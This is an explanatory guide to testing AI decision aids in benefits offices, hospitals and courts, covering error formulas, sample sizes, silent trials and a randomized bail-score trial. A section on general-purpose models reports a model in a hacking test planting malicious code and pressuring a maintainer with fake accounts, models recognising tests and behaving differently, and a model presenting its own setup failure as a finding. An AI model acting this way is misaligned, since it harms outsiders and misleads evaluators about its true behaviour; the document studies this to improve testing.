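The level determines the duties, including how far people must take part in the decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* says that projects at Levels II to IV need a peer review. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that manages a workload of claims gave the system 30 points. That put it at Level I, with no peer review and no duty to notify the people affected.

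Canada adds points across many topics, while the FDA combines two ratings, and the difference can matter for a grave decision. Canada's questions on impact carry at most 52 points and its single question on the type of decision carries 8, so a project with the maximum on both and nothing elsewhere would have 60 points, or 36%, and count as moderate. A project that serious would pick up points in other areas too, but the sum can still dilute the severity of a wrong decision, since the data questions alone carry 55 points.

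Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know how to answer a question. For a risk question, that makes a poorly understood system look safer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat partly offsets this by having departments complete the assessment twice, once when design begins and again before the system enters use. They must publish the final result and update it whenever the system's functions or scope change. An institution could copy the update rule, because a drafting tool's scope changes when it starts to inform decisions, even if its software stays the same.

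### How often a person with advice will be wrong

Neither FDA nor Canada gives a figure for how many errors are acceptable. For a yes-or-no decision, an institution can work out a sensible limit from four quantities:

- *p* is the share of cases in which the AI output is wrong
- *f* is the share of those wrong outputs that people follow
- *d* is the share of correct outputs that people wrongly overturn
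- *e* is the share of final decisions that are wrong

A final decision can be wrong in two ways. The AI is wrong and the person follows it, which happens in *p* × *f* of all cases, or the AI is right and the person overturns it, which happens in (1 − *p*) × *d* of them. When there are only two possible answers, overturning a wrong output always gives the right one. So:

*e* = *pf* + (1 − *p*)*d*

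A hypothetical benefits office decides 20,000 claims a year. Without AI, its staff get 8% of them, or 1,600, wrong. The AI is wrong in 6% of claims, staff follow 70% of its errors, and they overturn 3% of its correct outputs. The 70% is a guess, but it is close to Biro's finding that physicians missed about two thirds of the errors in their drafts. Following the AI's errors then produces 4.2% wrong decisions, and overturning its correct outputs produces 2.82%. The total is 7.02%, or 1,404 claims, which is 196 fewer than without AI.

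A small rise in the AI's error rate could erase this gain. Setting *e* to 8% and solving for *p* gives 0.05 ÷ 0.67, or about 7.5%, and above that rate the office makes more mistakes with the AI than without it. An AI with an error rate of 7.7% would be more accurate than the staff but would still make their decisions worse, because they would overturn more correct outputs than they caught errors. A pass mark of "better than our staff" would therefore be too low for this office.

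The table shows what happens if staff defer to the AI more, with the AI still wrong in 6% of claims.

| | AI errors followed | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong decisions a year | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | n/a | n/a | 1,600 | 8% |
| Staff with AI (*f* = 70%, *d* = 3%) | 840 | 564 | 1,404 | 7.02% |
| Staff who defer more (*f* = 90%, *d* = 1%) | 1,080 | 188 | 1,268 | 6.34% |
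| AI alone | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 | 6% |

More deference lowers the average error here because the AI judges more accurately than the staff do. The staff in the second row overturn 924 outputs a year, 564 of them wrongly. Their review would improve on the AI alone only if they overturned fewer than about 1.9% of its correct outputs, or caught more of its mistakes.

However, the staff who defer more catch only 120 of the AI's 1,200 errors, compared with 360 before, and the errors that get through are more likely to follow a pattern. This is because a system that misreads one kind of payslip will do so every time, while a caseworker's mistakes fall on different claimants from week to week. Deference also puts the office at greater risk if the AI gets worse, for example after an update. Once the AI's error rate passes about 9%, the deferential staff make more mistakes than the sceptical ones. At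 12% they would make 2,336 a year, compared with 2,208. Finally, claimants who have a right to a human decision get less human judgement.

The formula's result is only as accurate as the estimates of *p*, *f* and *d*. The office can estimate *p* by testing the system alone, but it can only guess *f* and *d* until it tests its staff. *f* and *d* may also change with *p*. Before the tests, the office can still use the formula to see which combinations of values would leave claimants worse off and set its pass marks well away from them.

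### How many cases the test needs

A small test can miss rare errors. Suppose the benefits office defines a serious error as refusing someone who has no other income, and finds none in 250 test claims. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* claims is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce no serious errors at least 5% of the time is about 3 ÷ *n*, or 1.2% for 250 claims. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

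With no serious errors in a test of 250 claims, the 95% upper confidence limit on the serious error rate is about 1.2%. With none in 1,250, it is about 0.24%. The office decides 20,000 claims a year, so these limits correspond to as many as 240 and 48 serious errors a year. A single serious error among the 250 would raise the limit to about 1.9%. These figures assume that the test claims are a random sample of those the office will face. A pilot that begins with a few hundred checked cases, such as Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, can catch common faults at that stage but provides little evidence about rare ones.

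Under the same rule, a standard for Drug A could be very hard to meet. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 participants sent home would have the reaction, the company would need about 3,000 participants whom the model classified as low-risk, with no reactions among them. Few early trials are that large, so the company might do better to reduce the model's influence, for example by shortening low-risk participants' hospital stays instead of sending them straight home.

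Measuring the rate of ordinary errors also requires a large sample. If the AI gets 15 of 250 test claims wrong, its measured error rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7% to 9.7%, which includes the 7.5% at which the benefit disappears. With 75 errors in 1,250 claims, the interval narrows to 4.8% to 7.5%. Even then, the office would barely have ruled out a loss, and only if its guesses about staff behaviour were right.

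Showing directly that staff do better with the AI is harder still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 7.02% at the usual 5% significance level, the office would have to assign about 11,300 claims to staff with the AI and as many to staff without it. That is more than it receives in a year. Detecting a fall from 8% to 6% would take about 2,550 claims in each group. The office should make this calculation before the test, since it may find that it can't confirm the improvement it hopes for. If so, it can require a larger improvement, run the test for longer or give the AI a smaller role.

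### Weighing the two kinds of error

The formula treats all wrong decisions as equally bad, and few people would agree with that. If a benefits office refuses someone who qualifies, that person may be unable to buy food. If it pays someone who doesn't qualify, the mistake costs public money, which the office can sometimes recover. When the AI flags claims to refuse, the wrongful refusals are false positives and the wrongful payments are false negatives. For a risk score in a bail hearing, like the one researchers tested in a Wisconsin court, a false positive can keep a harmless person in jail and a false negative can free someone who goes on to commit a crime.

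Suppose the benefits office's errors divide as follows, and the office considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful payment.

| | Staff alone | Staff with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 600 | 800 |
| Wrongful payments | 1,000 | 604 |
| All errors | 1,600 | 1,404 |
| Weighted total (each refusal counts as 3) | 2,800 | 3,004 |

With the AI, the office makes 196 fewer errors but does more harm. The decision changes from accepting the system to rejecting it once a wrongful refusal counts for about twice as much as a wrongful payment. Knowing this threshold helps when people can't agree on a weight, because an office divided between three and ten would reject the system at either weight.

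Many systems estimate a probability and act when it passes a threshold. The threshold implies a relative weight for the two possible errors, even if nobody has discussed it. Recommending refusal whenever a claim is more than 50% likely to be ineligible gives equal weight to refusing an eligible claim and paying an ineligible one. If wrongful refusal is three times as bad, refusing a claim that has probability *q* of being ineligible carries an expected harm of 3(1 − *q*), and paying it carries an expected harm of *q*, so refusal does less harm only when *q* is above 75%. A supplier that ships its product with the threshold at 50% has made a decision about benefits policy, probably without meaning to.

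Whoever is accountable for the policy, such as the head of the benefits programme, should set the weights after hearing from caseworkers and claimants. Analysts can show what each weight would lead to, but they have no special authority on how bad it is to go without rent money. The supplier shouldn't set the weights, because it gains from whichever ones make its product pass. The office may also want a fixed limit on wrongful refusals that applies however much the system reduces wrongful payments.

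### Groups hidden in the average

The average error rate can improve while one group of claimants does much worse. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 claims come from people with irregular earnings, and staff working alone get 8% of claims wrong in every group. With the AI, they get 15% of this group's claims wrong, so the group's errors rise from 80 to 150. The other 19,000 claims have 1,254 errors, or 6.6%. The overall rate is still 7.02%, and the office reports 196 fewer errors. For the group's error rate to reach 15% with the same staff behaviour as before, the AI would have to be wrong in about 18% of this group's claims, three times its average.

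One common cause is that the data used to build the model includes few people from the group. FDA warns that a model can then fit the available data too closely and perform worse for the people missing from it. The same scarcity makes the problem hard to find, because a random test of 250 claims would include only about 12 from people with irregular earnings. Even if none of those 12 contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors in the group could still be above 20%.

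The office therefore needs to name the groups it will check, and set a pass mark for each, before it draws the test claims. It can then include extra claims from small groups, though this won't always be enough. If a group sends in only 60 claims a year, a full year without a serious error would still be compatible with a serious error rate of about 5%, and the office may do better to keep deciding those claims without the AI.

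## Testing the system on its own

An institution considering promotion usually has a year or more of the system's drafts and a staff who like the system. This record is easy to obtain because it already exists, but it is a poor guide to how the system would perform as a decision input.

### What a drafting record leaves out

Suppose the rent office sent 4,000 AI-drafted letters last year and received 12 complaints about mistakes, or 0.3%. If caseworkers also corrected 288 wrong drafts before sending them, the system was wrong in 300 drafts, or 7.5%. The complaint rate measures the combined work of the system and the caseworkers, and nobody counted the corrections.

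An office that keeps both the draft and the final letter can find some of these errors by comparing the two. Someone would have to separate factual corrections from changes of tone, and the count would still be too low because editors miss errors. The physicians in Biro's simulated inbox caught only about a third of the planted errors. If caseworkers did no better, they would have sent out about two errors for every correction in the log.

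The cases also differ. Most of the letters are requests for a missing payslip. Recommendations matter most when a tenancy is disputed or the evidence is contradictory, and caseworkers may have written the letters in those cases themselves. An error in a recommendation does more harm than one in a letter. The supplier may also have replaced the underlying model in the spring, in which case half the record describes software the office no longer uses.

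The record is still worth keeping for the test designers. If caseworkers often had to correct the income of people with two jobs, the test should include many such people.

### Benchmark scores and an institution's own work

Suppliers often point to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that anyone can use to compare models. An index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Two models with the same score can differ a great deal on the work an institution does.

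*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee, and no model met it on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index.

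There was no such gap a month earlier. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models at that time, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). So models with nearly equal index scores had equal results on Epoch's work in October and a 17-point difference in November. The October study used only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so one or two tasks can move an average noticeably. Even so, nobody could have predicted the November gap from the index.

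Changing the tasks can also change which model comes first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) built GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks, with 14 specialist data suppliers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they report that GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on these tasks, but they call the same model bad at software engineering. GDPx deliberately leaves out government and real estate, so a city's rent office would learn very little from it. Even benchmarks that imitate paid work tend to use well-defined, self-contained tasks, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, but a claimant's file is rarely well-defined or self-contained.

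An Epoch score of 65% means that the output met 65% of the grading criteria, but Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up would have had no reason to suspect a setup mistake, and a caseworker who reads only a summary is in the same position.

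Epoch did find one task it could hand over, which was making basic charts. Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch dropped the task from the study and now partly automates it. It is reasonable to promote a system this way, one task at a time and after checking its results against the standard for human work. People have to do the checking, though, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

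### Past cases held back from development

An institution's own tests normally start with old cases whose outcomes it knows. Someone outside the development team sets these cases aside before work begins and releases them only when the system is finished, so the developers can't tune it to fit the cases.

The rent office could give developers its files from 2023 and 2024 and hold back those from 2025 for testing. This is closer to real use than a random split because the office will always apply the system to later cases than the ones used to develop it. All applications from one household should stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the system could score well by recognising a family from the developers' files.

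A held-back test is quick, harms nobody, and lets the office include extra cases from small groups. It works well for ruling out bad systems. If the software misses a third of the households that faced eviction last year, the office has little reason to continue evaluating it.

A pass is weaker evidence, partly because the old files may contain clues that won't exist when the caseworker needs the advice. A file from 2025 might include a note from a housing lawyer, added after the landlord had gone to court. A system that picks up on the note will look very accurate on old files and do much worse on new applications. Developers call this leakage. Preventing it takes the tedious work of rebuilding each file as it stood at the time of the decision.

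The recorded answer may also be wrong. If the office tests recommendations against what caseworkers decided in 2025, a perfect score means only that the system repeats their decisions, including the unfair ones. Testing against what later happened to each household is better, but the office's decisions affect those outcomes too. A household that received a grant may have avoided eviction because of it. Courts face a severe version of this problem, called selective labels, because a detained person cannot reoffend and the court therefore cannot observe what that person would have done if released.

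### A site that did not build the system

The next test takes place somewhere that was not involved in developing the system. Another hospital or city has different people, forms and record-keeping habits, and a system can depend on any of these without its makers realising.

One of the best-known examples is IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and gives its result without an eye specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy, at ten primary-care sites in the United States. The makers froze the software before the trial. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after a few hours of training. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin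 judged who had the disease, using more detailed images than the software received.

The trial set its pass marks in advance, at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Sensitivity was 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%, and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The software could analyse the images of 96.1% of participants. Sensitivity and specificity were both above their pass marks, but the interval for sensitivity starts below 85%. Neither the trial's rule nor the rent office's stricter one, which requires the whole interval to lie above the pass mark, is obviously right, but under the stricter rule IDx-DR would have passed on specificity and failed on sensitivity.

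A clinic can't tell from these figures alone how many of its referrals will be unnecessary, because that also depends on how common the disease is. If 240 of every 1,000 patients have it, close to the share in the trial, the software correctly refers about 209 of them and wrongly refers 71 others, so a quarter of the referrals are false alarms. If 100 of every 1,000 have it, the software correctly refers 87 and wrongly refers 84, so about half are false alarms. The software is equally good in both clinics, but a doctor should trust a positive result less where the disease is rarer.

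In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first system that FDA authorised to make such a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Evidence of a practical benefit came later, when Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination during a clinic visit or the usual referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the others. The accuracy trial could not have shown this, since the benefit came mostly from saving patients a second appointment.

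IDx-DR is also unusually well suited to being tested alone. It makes the diagnosis itself, so the software's accuracy is very nearly that of the diagnosis. When a system is only an input to a decision, the caseworker or doctor who weighs its output can make the final decision better or worse than that output.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals adopted the Epic sepsis model before it was independently tested. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, developed a score to predict sepsis using data from about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the score when Wong and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan,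 with an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had already recognised many of the patients it did find. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in time.

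The area under the curve, or AUC, is a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

Epic replied that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That may be a fair defence, but it also supports testing at each hospital, because a hospital that switched the score on without tuning it had no evidence that it worked there. In 2022 Epic revised the model, changed its definition of sepsis and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients first.

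A later study suggests why the model had originally looked better than it was. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, returned to the Michigan records to check when the model had raised its scores. The AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers left out everything after a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as chance. Much of its apparent skill had come from signs that doctors were already worried, a form of leakage that a held-back test can easily miss.

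An external test result from one hospital, good or bad, may not hold at another. Michigan's patients, for example, may have been harder to score than most. A buyer should therefore prefer tests at several outside sites to a test at one, and give the most weight to the site most like its own.

### Running the system silently

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, with their missing pages and late data, while the institution hides its output from the people deciding them. The output therefore can't influence the decisions, and the institution can later compare the two.

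*The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes a test at a children's hospital of a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model's AUC had been 0.90 in development, but it fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, when the researchers ran it silently on new patients, without using its predictions in their treatment. They found that the patients' ages, the proportions of obstructions on the left and right sides, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases.

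*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella et al., 2025) describes a more recent silent trial of software that predicts from slides of lung tumours whether the cancer has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects which drug the patient should get. Laboratories usually check for the mutation with a rapid molecular test, but this uses up tissue that they may need for fuller genetic sequencing. The software's AUC was 0.890 in the silent trial, higher than the 0.847 on slides from the developers' own hospital and the 0.870 on slides from other centres.

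The silent trial established that performance held up on live cases. The rise to 0.890 doesn't mean that the software improved, because the trial covered only samples from the original tumour, while the earlier figures also included tumours that had spread. The researchers also calculated that the software could have avoided up to 43% of the rapid tests without losing accuracy. That figure is a projection, because no doctor acted on the output, and doctors who distrusted the software might have ordered the rapid test anyway.

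Silent trials take longer than people expect. To narrow the interval for sensitivity to between 76% and 84%, the rent office needs about 400 households that faced eviction. If one applicant in five faces eviction, the office must run the system on 2,000 applications, which would take four months at 500 a month. It must then wait perhaps another six months to learn who was evicted. To finish sooner, the office could use an earlier sign, such as a court summons, if it checks how often a summons leads to eviction.

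The office should also decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output seems to reveal an emergency. If a hospital's system flags a child in danger, the hospital can't reasonably wait for the trial to end before acting. One solution is to have a clinician who isn't treating the patients review the most serious flags and intervene when necessary. Intervening spoils the comparison for those cases, so the researchers should record each one.

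Even a perfect silent trial leaves out the people who will use the advice. It can't show whether a caseworker would follow a wrong flag or ignore a right one.

### The three parts of clinical evaluation

In 2017 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD): Clinical Evaluation*, which divides the evidence for medical software into three parts. FDA adopted the document as guidance that year and withdrew it in January 2026, so a supplier that cites it as current FDA guidance is out of date. The division is still useful because any one part can fail while the other two look sound.

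Valid clinical association means that the output is connected to the condition it is supposed to indicate. Developers can often show this from existing research. For the rent office's score, the equivalent would be showing that missed payments and court letters precede evictions.

Analytical validation tests whether the software processes its inputs correctly and reliably. If the office's system reads a payslip for £1,450 as £14,500, it fails this test, however good the theory behind the score. Testers can check this with documents whose contents they know, and they should include crooked scans and handwritten notes.

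Clinical validation tests whether the output achieves its purpose for the intended patients in the intended setting. The trial of IDx-DR in primary-care clinics provided this kind of evidence. The original Epic model did not meet this standard at Michigan, even though fever and a fast heartbeat are undoubtedly associated with sepsis and there was no sign that the software was calculating incorrectly.

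The three tests in this section mostly address the third part. An institution that skips the first two parts may find that a system fails without learning why, because those parts help to locate the fault. The first two parts are harder to apply to a written summary, which has no single output to compare with a condition. For summaries, an institution can instead list the facts that a decision depends on, such as income, dependants and the date of any hearing, and check whether each summary includes them and gets them right.

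### Testing general-purpose models

Most drafting aids now run on general-purpose language models, which complicate the tests. An institution can withhold its old cases from its own developers, but it usually doesn't know what data the model's maker used for training. That data very likely includes published court judgments and well-known medical cases, so private files or cases that postdate the training are safer to test with. A language model can also give different answers to the same file, so testers should run each case several times and count a recommendation that keeps changing as a problem in itself.

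Some models can recognise a test. If a model behaves more carefully when its input looks like a test, its test results will overstate how well it performs in ordinary use.

The clearest recent evidence comes from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. The model tried to plant malicious code in an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

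AISI then investigated whether other models would do the same. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to raise the possibility, in the reasoning they write out before acting, that someone was testing whether they would stay within their limits, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

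A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of this kind. The question may have suggested the idea, so the true rate of recognition could be anywhere between the rate seen in the written reasoning and 45%.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may do things it would avoid if it treated its surroundings as real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning described the responses from its software tools as fabricated, so the 32% is hard to interpret. The researchers still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a simulation seriously. Mythos 5 had attacked real people it described as simulated.

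The problem predates these models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests. It did so more often in those about resisting shutdown or working with little supervision. UK AISI also cites models' growing awareness of tests as a reason to interpret its own results cautiously.

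All this evidence concerns risky behaviour by AI agents, mostly in hacking exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that it applies to other work. A model that summarises rent applications may well treat test files and real ones alike. But test files are often recognisable because they have invented names, complete paperwork and one obvious trap, and it takes little effort to make them more realistic.

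Testing should include watching what the model does, because its answers to questions may not match its behaviour. In one experiment, AISI researchers resumed the original hacking task after adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real outsider. Mythos 5 increasingly said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked every time it was left to continue the task. Even with an added section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. A supplier's demonstration in which the model correctly explains the eligibility rules is therefore weak evidence that it applies them.

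Sampling real cases without announcing it partly helps. The rent office could let the system process applications as usual, then pick 50 of them at random each week and have a caseworker who hasn't seen the output work through each file from scratch. The input can't reveal the check, because the office chooses the cases only after the system has produced its output. The office can begin this during the silent trial and compare the error rate with the one from the prepared tests. If the system does clearly worse on the sampled cases, the prepared tests were too easy or too recognisable, and the office should rely on the sample.

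Checking 50 files a week takes up a good part of someone's job, and it shows only how the system handles ordinary cases. In a year the office would check 2,600 files, and if it found no serious errors, it could put the rate below about 0.12%. It would still know little about how the system handles a forged document or a hidden instruction in an applicant's letter if neither had come up. Such cases need prepared tests, which a model may recognise as tests, so the office should also limit what the system can do. A summarising tool does not need to send emails or change records. AISI's own exercise reached real people because the test environment had internet access.

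## Testing whether judges decide better with a risk score

An institution can test whether its staff decide better with a system's output by showing them the output in randomly chosen cases and withholding it in the rest. A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, did this from 2017 to 2019 with a risk score for people awaiting trial.

At a first hearing, a judge decides whether a newly arrested person can go home until the trial. Keeping the person in jail may make them lose a job or home before any verdict, but they may miss their next court date or commit another crime if released.

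### The Public Safety Assessment

Arnold Ventures, a foundation, funded the development of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions have adopted. The PSA is a points formula, far simpler than a language model, but the same kind of trial can test any advice. The formula uses nine factors from a person's age, current charge and criminal history, and leaves out race and sex. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

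A second formula, which each county adapts to its own laws and policies, turns these scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, the recommendation was either a signature bond or cash bail. People with a signature bond are released after signing a promise to return to court, while people with cash bail must first deposit money.

The judge was free to ignore the PSA's bail recommendation, so for bail the PSA was a decision input. The PSA had a stronger role in setting supervision, such as how often a released person must check in. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that county staff automatically applied the recommended level of supervision if the judge did not set one. Judges rarely if ever did, so the PSA's supervision recommendation was a default.

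### How the trial worked

Court staff calculated the PSA for everyone. If the case number was even, they gave a printout to the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. If it was odd, the software blocked printing. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, so nobody could steer a particular defendant into either group. Each hearing took three to seven minutes. In both groups the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and heard from the two lawyers, so the trial compared ordinary practice with and without the PSA.

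Comparing the years before and after the county introduced the PSA would have been much less informative than the trial. At about the same time, the county shortened the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48 and began texting people about their court dates. Either change could have reduced jail time or missed hearings even if the PSA had no effect. In the trial, both changes affected the two groups equally.

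### Measuring a difference between two unknown error rates

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the first year of the trial to develop a way of comparing the judge's errors with and without the PSA. It counts two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested again. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again if released on a signature bond.

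The researchers can count the false negatives, but they can't count the cases of unnecessary cash bail because of selective labels. Nobody knows what a person who received cash bail would have done on a signature bond, since some of these people stayed in jail and the others had money at stake. The judge's total error rate is therefore unknown, with or without the PSA.

Researchers can still measure the difference between the two unknown rates. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives the counts for an earlier version of the same data.

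| | Judge alone (943 cases) | Judge with PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

False negatives, in the first row, were 1.1 percentage points lower with the PSA. For unnecessary bail, the method relies on random assignment, which made the share of defendants who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond about the same in both groups. If that share was 70%, and 52.4% of all defendants in the judge-alone group received a signature bond and had no new arrest, the remaining 17.6% must have received unnecessary bail. With the PSA, the same subtraction leaves 16.9%. If the true share was 75%, the two figures become 22.6% and 21.9%. The difference is 0.7 points in both cases, so the researchers can calculate it without knowing the true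 share.

The combined rate of the two kinds of error was just under 2 points lower with the PSA, but a simple 95% confidence interval for these counts runs from about 9 points fewer errors to about 5.5 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between defendants, also found no significant change. The first year's results therefore don't show that the PSA helped, though a worthwhile benefit remains possible.

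### What the PSA would have done alone

In no group did the PSA decide alone. Staff calculated its recommendation in every case, however, so the researchers could estimate what would have happened if the judge had always followed it. When the judge and the recommendation agree, they make the same errors, which cancel out. Any difference in unnecessary bail comes from the cases where they disagree:

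*U*(PSA) − *U*(judge) = *a* − *b*

- *U* is the share of all cases that end in unnecessary bail
- *a* is the share in which the PSA recommended bail, the judge gave a signature bond and the person had no new arrest
- *b* is the share in which the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed bail and the person would have had no new arrest on a signature bond

The court's records show *a* but not *b*, because the judge imposed bail in those cases and nobody saw what would have happened without it. But *b* must lie between zero and the share of cases in which the judge imposed bail against the recommendation, so the researchers can calculate a range for the difference but not a single figure.

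Suppose that in 100 cases the judge gives signature bonds to 20 people for whom the PSA recommended bail, and 15 of them have no new arrest. The judge also imposes bail on 10 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond. Anywhere from 0 to 10 of those people would have had no new arrest on a signature bond, so following the PSA alone would lead to between 5 and 15 more unnecessary bails than the judge imposed. It would also lead to anywhere from 5 fewer to 5 more false negatives, so these figures don't show whether the PSA or the judge would miss more new arrests.

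The real results followed a similar pattern. Following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary bail in a substantially larger share of cases than the judge's decisions did, while the difference in missed arrests was generally not significant. The judge's decisions were clearly preferable if one unnecessary bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as one missed arrest. At the lower weights the researchers tried, neither was clearly preferable.

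Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's input data to Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose between bail and release. Its choices, too, would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's in every group they examined. That result doesn't describe current models, which are far more capable. A court could test a newer model on the same records without new hearings, because the method needs only the model's recommendation for each case.

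### Interim and final results

The interim analysis covers 1,891 cases, counting only each person's first arrest in the study. The judge went against the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation raised his agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect was probably between about 2 and 10 points. The judge used the printout, but his decisions did not become significantly more accurate. When the researchers looked at which kinds of case warranted providing the PSA, they found a benefit only for people with high scores and a violence flag. Limiting the PSA to those people would have prevented about one error per 100 cases.

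Ben-Michael and colleagues present these figures to illustrate their method. The final results, from all 30 months of the trial, had come out earlier, in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues). They again showed modest changes in the direction of the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% received signature bonds when the judge had the PSA, compared with 58% when he did not. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. The share of people with a new arrest did not change significantly (28% with the PSA and 27% without), and neither did missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

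Danser and colleagues conclude that the PSA did no harm. That seems a little generous, because more people with a score of 5 had to find the money for bail and safety in the county did not measurably improve. But the interim report found that bail decisions varied less from case to case when the judge had the PSA, and a county might value that consistency even if accuracy stayed the same.

The researchers offer two tentative explanations for the lack of effect. One is that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at fairly similar rates. Selective labels weaken this evidence, because it covers only people who left jail before their case ended. The other explanation is that bail seldom affects behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would break the rules on a signature bond but follow them on cash bail.

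If bail changes the behaviour of 5% of people, as estimated, the trial had almost no chance of finding an effect on new arrests. The PSA changed the judge's decision to match the recommendation in about 5.6% of cases, so a change in behaviour among 5% of the people in those cases would shift the rate of new arrests by roughly 0.3 percentage points. Detecting such a small change reliably would take more than 300,000 cases in each group.

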